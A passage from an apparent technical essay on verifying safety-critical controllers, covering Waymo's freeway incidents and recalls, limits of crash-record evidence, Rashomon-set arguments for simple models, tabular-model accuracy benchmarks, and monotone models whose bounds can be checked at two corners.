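A test record covers only the conditions tested. Waymo's comparison with human drivers is limited to surface streets because its cars had driven too few freeway miles. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that several cars had entered an active construction closure and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

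*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes 11 incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9. None caused a collision or an injury, so they do not contradict the 82 percent figure. A car can repeatedly mishandle an uncommon situation and still have an excellent average. Because many cars share the same software, a fault can also affect an entire fleet at once. Waymo's recall for closed lanes covered 4,488 vehicles.

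Opacity matters even to someone who cares only about results. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that an opaque medical model is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that the model will work beyond the cases used to develop it. The same concern applies when a driverless taxi moves from city streets to freeways. If a decision tree had been choosing the car's actions, engineers could have searched its leaves for any that would steer the car into a closed lane. But that search would help only if the car's perception software recognized the lane as closed.

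### New software

An update can make a test record obsolete. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Waymo combines the miles from many software releases because dividing them would leave too little data for each, and it says recent miles make up a larger share of the total.

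Human drivers have 0.21 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles in Waymo's comparison. By the 3/n rule, a new release would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that its rate was lower. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it could cover that distance within weeks if every car ran the new release. To show a lower rate of deaths, the release would need 275 million miles without a death, and engineers would probably change it before then.

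Updates meant to fix a fault can also fail. After similar construction-zone incidents in May 2026, Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that US regulators are also investigating whether an earlier update failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of those violations happened after the update.

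A proof also has to be repeated when the controller changes. For a small controller, engineers can often do this in seconds or hours, before anyone rides in the car, whereas a crash record accumulates only after release. Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough by testing it against acceptance criteria, not by using its crash record. It sets out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

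### Systems with little exposure

Few safety-critical controllers will ever have a record like Waymo's. Twenty surgical robots that each perform 200 operations a year would need seven and a half years without a failure, running the same software throughout, to show that their failure rate was below 1 in 10,000 operations. Thirty dockings without a failure would show only that a spacecraft controller's failure rate was probably below about 10 percent.

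Waiting for better evidence can also cause harm. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study which found that releasing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for a much safer version. That argument needs some evidence that the first version is at least slightly safer, and a new kind of controller has no operating record to provide it.

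Simulation can supply millions of trials before release, but the 3/n bound then applies to failures in the simulator. Its usefulness depends on how well the simulator represents the real environment, just as the usefulness of a closed-loop proof depends on its model. An engineer who trusts a simulator enough to approve a surgical robot after 30,000 simulated operations has little reason to distrust a proof based on the same model, although the proof may require too much computation.

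## Do simple and accurate models usually exist? The Rashomon-set argument

The moral case for a black-box controller depends on every verifiable controller doing more harm. If a simple controller performs as well as the best network, engineers can require verifiability and lose almost no performance. Cynthia Rudin, Lesia Semenova and their co-authors argue that simple models as accurate as the best complex ones usually exist for one large group of prediction problems, and that analysts can often tell that such a model exists before finding it.

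The Rashomon-set argument begins with the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that, for many datasets, a large number of different models have nearly the same error and no single model is best. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters describe the same crime in different ways.

### Rashomon sets and ratios

Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees of depth 5, and let L(f) be the average loss of model f on a dataset, such as its share of wrong answers. If f* has the lowest loss in F, the Rashomon set for a margin θ is

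R(F, θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}

If the best tree is wrong in 10 percent of cases and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every tree that is wrong in at most 11 percent. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of models in the class that belong to this set. If 2,000 of a million trees qualify, the ratio is 0.2 percent. For models with continuous parameters, the ratio is calculated from volumes instead of counts.

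*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) distinguishes this set from the true Rashomon set, which uses expected loss on new cases instead of loss on the training data. The true set matters more for deployment, but it depends on an unknown distribution, so nobody can compute it.

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), accuracy and interpretability conflict only when the set of accurate models, called the Rashomon set, contains no interpretable one. Likewise, restricting controllers to a verifiable family loses little accuracy when the Rashomon set of the unrestricted class contains a member of that family. The existence argument gives conditions under which it must.

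### The existence argument

A simplified version of the argument treats the simple class as a random sample from a larger class. Suppose the larger class contains 100,000 models and 1 percent of them are good. If the sample had 526 models, then with 99 percent probability its best model would come with a guarantee of near-optimal performance. If only 0.1 percent were good, the sample would need 5,156 models. Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial, because nobody chooses a simple class at random.

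Their main argument replaces chance with distance. The distance between two models measures how much their outputs differ, either on average or at the input where they differ most. The argument has five steps:

1. Take a complex class and a simple class inside it, such as all decision trees and the trees with at most 20 leaves.
2. Assume that every model in the complex class's Rashomon set has a simple model within distance δ.
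3. Fit as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as possible into the Rashomon set. A ball contains every model within δ of its centre.
4. By the assumption in step 2, each ball contains at least one simple model.
5. Because the balls do not overlap, these simple models are all different. If the set holds B balls, it therefore holds at least B simple models.

The argument also assumes that the loss is bounded and smooth, so that moving a model by a distance δ changes its loss by at most Kδ for some constant K. Without smoothness, a simple model could be close to a good model and still perform badly. To conclude that the simple models will do well on new cases, Semenova and colleagues assume that all the data come independently from one fixed distribution. They acknowledge that most of these conditions are hard to check in practice.

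The argument depends mainly on the assumption that every good complex model has a close simple neighbour. This includes the best complex model, so some simple model has a loss at most Kδ above the best. If Kδ is no greater than θ, that simple model is in the Rashomon set, however small the set is. The size of the set only affects how many more good simple models there are.

### How close a simple model can get

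Whether a simple model can approximate a function closely enough depends on the function and its number of inputs. Decision trees are piecewise constant, meaning they give one output in each region. By a standard result, a piecewise constant function with N regions can approximate a smooth function of d inputs with an error of at most a constant times N^(−1/d). Halving this bound takes 2^d times as many regions, or 32 times as many for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 4,096 times as many for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. The result is for a fixed grid, but a tree that places its splits well may need far fewer regions.

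In 2024 Rudin and colleagues defended the assumption for trees. They pointed out that a boosted ensemble, which adds up many small trees, is equivalent to a single deeper tree, and that shallow trees can approximate deep trees that do not overfit.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied when shallow trees can imitate a fixed yes-or-no rule. For any rule and any sufficiently simple set of tests, they prove that exactly one of these statements is true:

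- Trees cannot approximate the rule to every desired accuracy.
- Trees can approximate it, but the required accuracy does not determine how deep they must be.
- One fixed depth is enough for every data distribution and every level of accuracy.

Bressan and colleagues give the example of a rule that accepts points inside a ball. Trees that test only one coordinate cannot reproduce this rule. Trees whose tests have flat boundaries at any angle can, but Bressan and colleagues expect these trees to grow as the data concentrate near the ball's surface. If no data fall within a gap around the surface, a fixed depth is enough.

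Controllers often operate without such a gap. A monitor that brakes at the last safe moment acts exactly at its boundary. If we ignore reaction time, a vehicle that can brake at 8 m/s² must start when the distance to an obstacle falls to v²/16. An axis-aligned tree can only approximate this curve with steps, and to be safe, each step must use the braking distance for the highest speed it covers. With steps of 5 m/s up to a speed of 30 m/s, the tree brakes as much as 17 m too early. Steps of 1 m/s reduce this to less than 4 m but require 30 distance thresholds instead of six.

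If engineers gave the tree the distance minus v²/16 as an extra input, a single test would reproduce the curve exactly. Whether a simple model exists therefore depends partly on the inputs engineers provide.

How the distance between two controllers is measured also matters for safety. Similar outputs at every input rule out a large difference in an emergency, but similar outputs on average do not. For a choice between braking and not braking, only average similarity is realistic, because if the controllers' decision boundaries differ even slightly, they disagree completely at every input between the two boundaries.

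### Why noise enlarges the Rashomon set

Noise in the data tends to make more models look equally good. Suppose two classifiers give different yes-or-no answers in a share m of cases, and the first is right in all of them. Their error rates then differ by m. Now suppose that each recorded label is wrong with probability r. Where the classifiers disagree, the first appears wrong with probability r and the second with probability 1 − r, so on average their measured error rates differ by

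m(1 − r) − m·r = m(1 − 2r)

With m = 0.05, the gap is 0.05 without noise and 0.02 at r = 0.3. If the margin θ is 0.03, the second classifier is outside the Rashomon set without noise but inside it with noise. In general, a margin of θ on noisy labels admits the same models as a margin of θ/(1 − 2r) on clean ones, which here is 0.075. Analysts would also need about six and a half times as many test cases to be equally confident that the smaller gap is real.

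The meaning of the smaller gap depends on where the noise comes from. If the outcomes are random, as when borrowers with identical records may or may not repay a loan, the second classifier really is only 2 percentage points worse. If the noise comes from recording errors, the second classifier is still wrong in 5 percent more cases, and the bad records make the gap look smaller. This matters for a controller because failing to brake is just as dangerous when the training data are mislabeled.

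Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, give a longer explanation that includes the analyst's behaviour:

1. Noise in the labels increases the variance of the loss. For a model that is wrong in 10 percent of cases, flipping 30 percent of the labels raises the measured error to 34 percent and the variance from 0.09 to 0.22.
2. Higher variance tends to widen the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data.
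3. An analyst who sees this gap in validation switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, good models make up a larger share of the total. By the existence argument, an even simpler class may then contain a good model too.

Their experiments support the last step. On 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as trees became deeper or as linear models used more variables. When they added label noise to 12 datasets, the number of good trees of depth 4 rose on average. They concede that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds.

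The analyst might not switch to a simpler class, since there is no reason to simplify a large network that does well in validation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys explanations of why modern neural networks generalize well outside the conditions of classical learning theory. These explanations appeal to simplicity, but only as a preference for simpler functions among those that fit the data perfectly. A network that is simple in this sense can still have millions of weights and be very hard to verify.

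### Rudin's limit on the claim

Breiman thought that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict in predictive models, and he called this the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the Rashomon effect removes this conflict for most tabular data with noisy outcomes. She suggests that Breiman saw a conflict because the simple models he considered were linear models and trees built with CART, which does not optimize the tree as a whole. Modern algorithms can find accurate, sparse trees in seconds or minutes.

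Rudin also recalls a reply to Breiman from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores. Hoadley found that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well, and that a large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights.

However, Rudin writes that the effect "may not exist for non-noisy problems to the same extent". A problem is noisy if the same input can lead to different outcomes. Deciding whether a photograph contains a chair is non-noisy, because the photograph determines the answer. Rudin classes computer vision and language as non-noisy and grants that extremely complex neural networks dominate both.

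A Rashomon set can also be large when the data has little noise. In 2024 Rudin and colleagues gave the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which almost any method does well because the digits are easy to tell apart. They also noted that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated function determines the labels without noise.

### Why controllers are a harder case

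Many control problems are closer to Rudin's non-noisy problems. In CartPole, the current state and the action determine the next state. A tree that imitates a fixed teacher network also learns from labels without noise. Real vehicles face wind, sensor errors and unpredictable pedestrians, so the noise argument partly applies to them. But the right action is not random when an obstacle is 10 m ahead of a fast-moving vehicle.

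Controllers also tend to have more training data, which reduces another advantage of simple models, their lower risk of overfitting. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, divide a model's error into two parts. Approximation error is the lowest error any model in the class can achieve. Estimation error is the additional error from choosing a model using limited data. Restricting the class can never reduce approximation error, but it may reduce estimation error by making overfitting less likely. The table gives an invented example.

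| | Unrestricted class | Simple class |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 2% | 4% |
| Estimation error with little data | 5% | 1% |
| Total error with little data | 7% | 5% |
| Total error with unlimited data | 2% | 4% |

With little data, the restriction improves accuracy by 2 percentage points. With unlimited data, the estimation error disappears and the restriction lowers accuracy by 2 points. Engineers who train a controller in a simulator can generate as much data as their computing budget allows, so the restriction is more likely to reduce accuracy for them than for a hospital with a few thousand patient records.

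A lack of noise can favour complex models further. When the best model in a class has almost no error, 100 times as much data can reduce the estimation error by a factor of 100. Otherwise, the standard bounds guarantee only a factor of 10. If only the complex class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error may therefore fall faster as data is added, despite the size of the class.

These results are about single predictions, but a controller's errors can accumulate, so a small loss of accuracy on single decisions doesn't guarantee a small loss of return. Suppose a controller earns one point per step for up to 200 steps, and any wrong action ends the episode before that step earns a point. If it chooses wrongly in 0.1 percent of steps, it loses about 19 of the 200 points on average. At 1 percent, it loses about 114. If the next action could correct a mistake, the same 1 percent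 error rate might barely reduce the total.

One could instead define a controller's Rashomon set by its return, as all policies π with J(π) ≥ J(π*) − θ, where π* is the best policy. But this makes the existence argument's other assumptions doubtful. A slight delay in braking can turn a safe stop into a crash, so the return may not change smoothly with the policy. The data also no longer come from one fixed distribution, because each policy leads the system into different states.

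On the other hand, many control decisions hardly matter, such as when the ball in Pong is far away, so very different policies can perform equally well. This probably helps explain why a tree with a single test could balance the pole in CartPole, even though the task has no noise. But a controller has the least freedom when safety is at stake, for example just before the ball passes the paddle or when a vehicle reaches its stopping distance.

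### Small optimal trees for mazes

*There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) proves that a shallow decision tree can be optimal for one kind of control problem, even without noise. An agent in a d-dimensional maze with k box-shaped obstacles moves one unit along one axis at each step and tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. Every such maze has an optimal policy that is a decision tree with depth of order log k + 2^d. The tree is oblique, meaning each test can compare a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold.

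In two dimensions, the construction works as follows:

1. Extend the edges of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze, and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles, each either completely free or completely blocked.
2. Compute the shortest path to the goal from every corner, meaning every point where two lines cross.
3. When the agent is inside a rectangle, add its distance to each corner of the rectangle to that corner's distance to the goal. Send it to the corner with the lowest total.
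4. Turn this policy into a tree. The upper tests find the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines, and the lower tests compare the corners.

The policy is optimal because at least one shortest path always passes through a corner. If the goal is three squares to the right and four squares up, with nothing in the way, there are 35 shortest paths, and the policy can follow whichever is easiest to describe. This resembles the Rashomon argument, but here the freedom to choose comes from ties between optimal policies. The policy remains optimal if every move has a fixed chance of failing and leaving the agent in place.

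The result guarantees few tests per decision, but it doesn't guarantee a small tree. With ten obstacles in two dimensions, there can be 21 lines in each direction and 441 corners. A decision then takes about 13 tests, but the tree can have hundreds of leaves, too many for a person to read easily. The 2^d term also grows quickly, reaching 4,096 in 12 dimensions.

The algorithm builds the tree from a complete map of the obstacles, so the proof doesn't show that a learning algorithm would find that tree. Mansour and colleagues also note that strong complex policies exist for Go, chess and Atari games, and that nobody knows how much performance an interpretable policy would lose there. Their theorem shows that a control problem with the right geometry can have a simple optimal solution, but most physical systems have momentum and other dynamics that this kind of maze leaves out.

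### A simple model can exist and be hard to find

Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which a simple, easy-to-read rule exists but is hard to learn. The rule has the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. No efficient algorithm can reliably learn rules in this form unless two classes of computational problems that most experts believe to be different are in fact the same.

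The task becomes easy if the learner may give its answer in a longer form. Any such rule is equivalent to a list of short clauses, such as "x or y or not z", that must all hold. With 20 variables there are at most 64,000 possible clauses, and an efficient algorithm can learn which of them to include. Requiring the short form therefore makes the problem intractable, even though both forms can represent the rule perfectly.

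Semenova and colleagues likewise note that finding the best sparse tree or rule list can be NP-hard. They recommend running several standard learning methods first. If very different methods perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worthwhile. They also tracked training error and the Rashomon ratio on 52 datasets as the models became more complex. In every case, the error fell and then levelled off while the ratio shrank, and the complexity at which the error levelled off was often a good choice. Engineers could try similar comparisons with controllers, but this evidence comes from prediction tasks.

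Poor search methods can also make simple models look worse than they are. Rudin and colleagues report that CART rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, even when analysts rerun it on many subsamples. VIPER uses CART to fit its trees, so some of the return it loses may come from CART's search rather than from the limits of trees.

### Equal performance does not mean equal safety

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) tested how much equally good policies can differ when conditions change. Its definition of a Rashomon set is stricter, requiring that the policies learned from the same data and behave identically but work differently inside.

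In their environment, a simulated taxi must deliver passengers without running out of fuel. They used a model checker to compute an optimal policy for completing five jobs, then trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, each with a different random seed. To compare the networks, they recorded every state each one could reach and the probability of each transition, which together describe its behaviour exactly.

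Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always completed five jobs. The other 18 sometimes or always failed, although they had learned from the same data. The 82 successful networks often differed in which inputs affected their outputs most. Gross and colleagues then tested five of these 82 with more jobs. The table shows the probability of completing every job.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
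|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Network 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| Network 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Network 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Network 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority vote of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These networks were indistinguishable under an exact analysis at five jobs, but at seven jobs their success rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The majority vote matched the best network at seven jobs but failed completely at eight.

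Gross and colleagues also considered a policy that may take any action that at least one of the five networks would choose. A model checker found a way to complete all ten jobs every time using only these actions. It examined 6,209 states, compared with 72,064 in the full model. This is a best case, because the model checker picks the right action whenever the networks' choices differ.

Every policy tested was a neural network, so the experiment did not examine whether a simple policy would perform as well or cope better with extra jobs. The results still show that choosing freely among equally good policies can be risky if operating conditions may change.

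Controllers with nearly equal average error rates can also differ in safety under the original conditions. Suppose a vehicle needs emergency braking in 1 of every 10,000 decisions. A controller that never brakes in an emergency, but otherwise makes the same decisions as the best controller, has an error rate only 0.01 percentage points higher, so it is in the Rashomon set if the margin is 1 percentage point.

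A large Rashomon set can still help engineers find a safe model. Rudin and colleagues describe algorithms that list every good sparse tree for a dataset, so that users can pick those that meet an extra requirement, such as monotonicity. Engineers could use the same approach to find trees that pass a proof. In the braking example, a program could keep only the trees that brake everywhere in the required box. This might reduce performance less than altering a finished tree until it passes. But the existing algorithms score models on a fixed dataset, so a version for controllers would also have to evaluate each candidate in its environment.

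A complete list can also show that no good simple model of a given kind exists, which a failed search cannot. This matters for the weak rule, under which anyone who wants to deploy a black box must provide such evidence. A solver can sometimes provide it for small control tasks. For example, on the navigation task described earlier, the solver's tree of depth 2 performed far worse than its tree of depth 3. The number of possible trees grows rapidly with their depth and the number of inputs, so for a real vehicle or aircraft, engineers will usually have to build both a simple controller and a black box and compare them.

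## What sparse, additive and monotone predictors lose in accuracy

Researchers have compared simple models with black boxes far more often in prediction than in control, mostly on tables where each row is a case and each column is an input. The usual black box for such data is a boosted tree ensemble, in which each new tree corrects earlier trees' errors. It is usually built with LightGBM, XGBoost or CatBoost. The usual additive model is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which adds together curves for single inputs and surfaces for selected pairs.

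### Additive models against boosted trees

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) compared how well ten kinds of model identified the 5.7 percent of 442,067 people in a US health survey who reported having had a heart attack. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen person who reported a heart attack above a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

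With all 39 inputs, every model scored between 0.8905 and 0.8933. Two of those inputs, a chest scan and a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, may be consequences of a heart attack, so the main comparison left them out. The EBM then scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large pretrained network. Bin Tareaf and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.005 as unimportant. By that standard, the EBM was statistically equivalent to eight of the nine models compared with it and did better than the ninth. At a threshold chosen to detect about 85 percent of patients, the EBM and XGBoost both classified 67.9 percent of healthy people as healthy.

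Plain logistic regression also came within 0.004 of the best score, so the survey seems to contain little structure that only a complex model can use. This limits how far the result extends to other data.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) covered more varied problems, with 24 real and 16 synthetic datasets. The comparison included two sparse methods. RuleFit extracts rules from a tree ensemble and keeps a small weighted set. IAIML-R, Krishnamoorthy's own method, looks for pairs of inputs that are informative only in combination.

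| Model | Mean AUC, real data | Mean AUC, synthetic data | Average size on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 0.9295 | 3,051 leaves |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 0.9350 | 2,278 table cells |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 0.9301 | 1,674 leaves |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 0.9289 | 133 rules and terms |
| IAIML-R | 0.9002 | 0.9259 | 140 patterns and inputs |

On the real data, the additive model, an explainable boosting machine (EBM), lost almost no accuracy, while the sparse models lost about 0.009. The EBM's additive form matters more for verification than its size, because it lets a program bound each curve and surface separately.

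Sparse models did better when data were scarce. On three medical datasets with 155 to 768 patients, the better of Krishnamoorthy's two variants beat every other model by 0.005 to 0.010, probably because a small model is less likely to overfit.

In *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026) also found that the EBM and a tuned LightGBM performed almost equally on average across 32 yes-or-no tasks, with mean AUCs of 0.895 and 0.894. The models differed widely on some datasets. On one about electricity prices, the EBM's log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, was 0.253, compared with 0.143 for LightGBM.

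### Comparisons among interpretable models

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and co-authors, which focused on additive models, as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Its own study covers 216 real datasets but cannot measure the gap to black boxes, because all 16 methods it ranks are interpretable. The EBM came first in regression, where the target is a number, and had a slight lead in classification, where most of the other methods were hard to separate.

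The study bears on Rudin's claim that standard tree-building algorithms make simple models look worse than they are. Billa and colleagues compared standard trees, limited to a depth of 6, with trees from GOSDT, which searches for the best sparse tree. On these datasets, GOSDT's better search produced much smaller trees, but they were slightly less accurate than the standard ones.

Billa and colleagues also report an "interpretability tax", by which they mean training time. GOSDT took roughly 100 times as long to train as a standard tree. This figure does not measure the verifiability tax, which is a loss of return.

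### The newest tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models have replaced boosted trees as the most accurate models for many tables. They are networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them synthetic. Such a network reads the labelled rows of a new dataset along with the case it has to predict, usually without further training.

The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) compares such models with older ones on 51 datasets, using Elo ratings, as in chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point lead means winning on about 91 percent of datasets, and a default random forest, an older kind of tree ensemble, is rated 1,000. A second measure, improvability, is how much lower the best method's error is than the rated method's, averaged over datasets. The next table gives October 2026 results from *TabAbax* (2026), which lists 99 methods. The last three rows are for tuned ensembles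 of each model.

| Model | Elo, all datasets | Improvability, 13 regression datasets | Improvability, 38 classification datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 10.6% | 19.3% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 16.4% | 22.1% |
| Linear model | 988 | 38.7% | 32.1% |

At these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on 71 percent of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on 98 percent. But Elo ignores the size of each win, so a model can win nearly every time by a small amount. An improvability of 22 percent could mean an AUC of 0.91 where the best model reaches 0.93. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical accuracy advantage of foundation models over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points.

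The EBM has fallen further behind because competing models improved. Its improvability across all datasets rose from 14.4 percent in June 2025 to 20.6 percent in October 2026. LightGBM's rose more, from 8.3 to 17.1 percent.

The two foundation models in the heart-attack study, TabICL and TabPFN v2, now have classification ratings of 1,405 and 1,279, and the EBM has a rating of 1,302. The EBM's near-tie with them is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a model rated above 1,900, although even a model rated that high might not do much better on the survey used in the study.

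Newer foundation models make it harder to choose between accuracy and proof. TabAbax has about 29 million parameters, roughly 400 times as many as the vision transformers that verifiers had difficulty handling in 2025, and its output depends on the data rows it is given as well. Speed is also an obstacle. In the heart-attack study, TabICL took 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, while the EBM took 0.1 seconds.

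### Where simple models fall far behind

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, report much larger losses for single trees and linear models on some datasets. They used macro F1, which scores each class by the share of its cases the model finds and the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, then averages the scores with equal weight for each class.

| Dataset | Classes | XGBoost | Single tree | Logistic regression |
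|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 2 | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.782 |
| Churn (bank customers) | 2 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.601 |
| Credit (loan risk) | 2 | 0.716 | 0.645 | 0.701 |
| Spambase (email) | 2 | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.921 |
| Car (purchase ratings) | 4 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.358 |
| Covertype (forest types) | 7 | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.476 |
| Gesture (phases of a gesture) | 5 | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.224 |

The three datasets with the widest gaps all have more than two classes. On each of the others, either the tree or the linear model came within 0.04 of XGBoost. Macro F1 contributes to the difference because it weights all classes equally, so a model that misses a rare class loses that class's full share of the score.

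Car is also free of noise. According to Cheon and colleagues, its labels come from a hierarchical decision model that combines six inputs. An EBM classified 96.6 percent of its cases correctly, compared with 99.8 percent for LightGBM. On Gesture, by contrast, even XGBoost does poorly. Its rows are successive frames of video, so if the researchers split them at random, flexible models may have had an advantage because some test frames were almost identical to training frames.

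Additive models lose more accuracy in regression. Cheon and colleagues compared an EBM with default settings to a tuned LightGBM on 35 regression tasks. LightGBM had the lower error on 30 of them, and on the median task the EBM's error was about 7 percent higher. Part of that difference may arise because only LightGBM was tuned. The table shows five tasks that involve physical systems.

| Task | EBM error | LightGBM error | Difference for the EBM |
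|---|---|---|---|
| Torque in a robot arm (SARCOS) | 2.57 | 2.12 | 21% higher |
| Stability of a power grid | 0.0088 | 0.0068 | 28% higher |
| Position of a robot arm (kin8nm) | 0.164 | 0.106 | 55% higher |
| Noise from an airfoil | 1.90 | 1.15 | 66% higher |
| Naval propulsion plant | 0.00051 | 0.00067 | 25% lower |

The EBM's error was more than 20 percent higher on eight tasks. On all eight, LightGBM's error was less than half that of a model that always predicts the average, so the inputs largely determined the answer. This fits the earlier argument that simple models are less competitive when there is little noise, as in many control problems.

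Additive models can lose accuracy when three or more inputs act jointly. Let y = x₁x₂x₃, where each input is independently +1 or −1. Knowing x₁ and x₂ doesn't help predict y, because x₃ is equally likely to make it +1 or −1. The average of y is therefore 0 for every value of one input and every combination of two, so the model's one-input curves and two-input surfaces are all flat, and the best additive model predicts 0 everywhere. Cheon and colleagues ran a similar test with continuous inputs, and the EBM did no better than a constant.

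The paper's own method, MJBoost, models interactions among more than two inputs by adding units of the form g(φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + …), where g and each φ are curves. On kin8nm its error was 0.071, a third lower than LightGBM's. Across all 35 tasks, it was significantly more accurate than LightGBM on 10 and less accurate on 12. An engineer could bound one unit over a box of inputs by summing the minimums and the maximums of its inner curves, then finding the range of g between those two sums. Adding the bounds for all units would give a sound bound on the whole model, but MJBoost may use thousands of units, so that bound could be too loose to prove much.

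### How to make a model monotone

Monotone models can include interactions among any number of inputs, provided the output never moves in the wrong direction. Several methods can enforce this constraint.

In a boosted tree ensemble, the training program rejects any split on speed that would give faster vehicles a lower output. It must also stop later splits from reversing the order. If the slow side of a split has an output of 2 and the fast side an output of 4, the program can cap all later outputs on the slow side at 3 and keep those on the fast side at 3 or more. The ensemble adds up the trees' outputs, so if no tree's output falls as speed rises, the total never falls either.

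Designers can make a neural network monotone by forbidding negative weights and using neurons whose output never falls as their input rises. If the network's output should fall as an input such as distance rises, they reverse that input's sign. With ReLU neurons, such a network can represent only functions that never become less steep as the inputs rise, so it cannot represent a braking command that levels off at the brakes' limit. Using neurons with S-shaped activation functions, or taking the minimum over groups of neurons, removes this restriction.

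A lattice stores output values at the points of a grid and interpolates between them. Training keeps each value at least as high as the value at the neighbouring point with a lower input. Even with two grid points per input, 12 inputs require 4,096 values, so designers usually combine many small lattices.

Engineers can also train an ordinary network with a penalty for slopes in the wrong direction, then use a verifier to try to prove that no such slope remains. If the proof fails, they increase the penalty and retrain. This gives the network more freedom, but the proof can be as hard as any other proof about a neural network. The proof has to succeed only once, and the network is then as easy to check as any other monotone model.

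### Checking two corners

Suppose a small network recommends a deceleration y, in m/s², from a vehicle's speed v and its closeness to an obstacle c, where c is 50 m minus the distance:

h₁ = max(0, 0.2v + 0.1c − 3), h₂ = max(0, 0.1v + 0.3c − 8), y = h₁ + 0.5h₂

All the weights on v, c, h₁ and h₂ are positive, so y can only rise as v or c rises. An engineer wants the range of y for speeds of 10 to 20 m/s and distances of 20 to 30 m, which means c lies between 20 and 30.

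- Lowest corner (v = 10, c = 20): h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and y = 1.
- Highest corner (v = 20, c = 30): h₁ = 4, h₂ = 3 and y = 5.5.

Every other point in the box has a speed and a closeness between those of the two corners, so its output lies between 1 and 5.5. This range is exact because the network reaches both ends of it. This proves that the network never outputs more than 6 m/s² in this box. The point at 10 m/s and 30 m disproves the claim that it always outputs at least 2 m/s².

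Two evaluations are enough even for a box with 12 inputs, which has 4,096 corners. This is especially useful for tree ensembles, which are otherwise hard to verify. Interval bound propagation, which was too loose in the earlier lane-keeping example, is exact for a network without negative weights because every neuron reaches its lowest value at the same corner.

If a model is monotone in nine of its 12 inputs, an engineer can fix those nine at their extremes and use an ordinary verifier to search over the other three. Checking a region that is not a box takes more evaluations. To check that a vehicle brakes whenever its distance is below v²/16, an engineer could divide speeds up to 30 m/s into 30 slices, enclose each slice in a box, and check one corner of each box. The boxes extend slightly beyond the region, so this check is sound but may raise false alarms.

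### When the assumed direction is wrong

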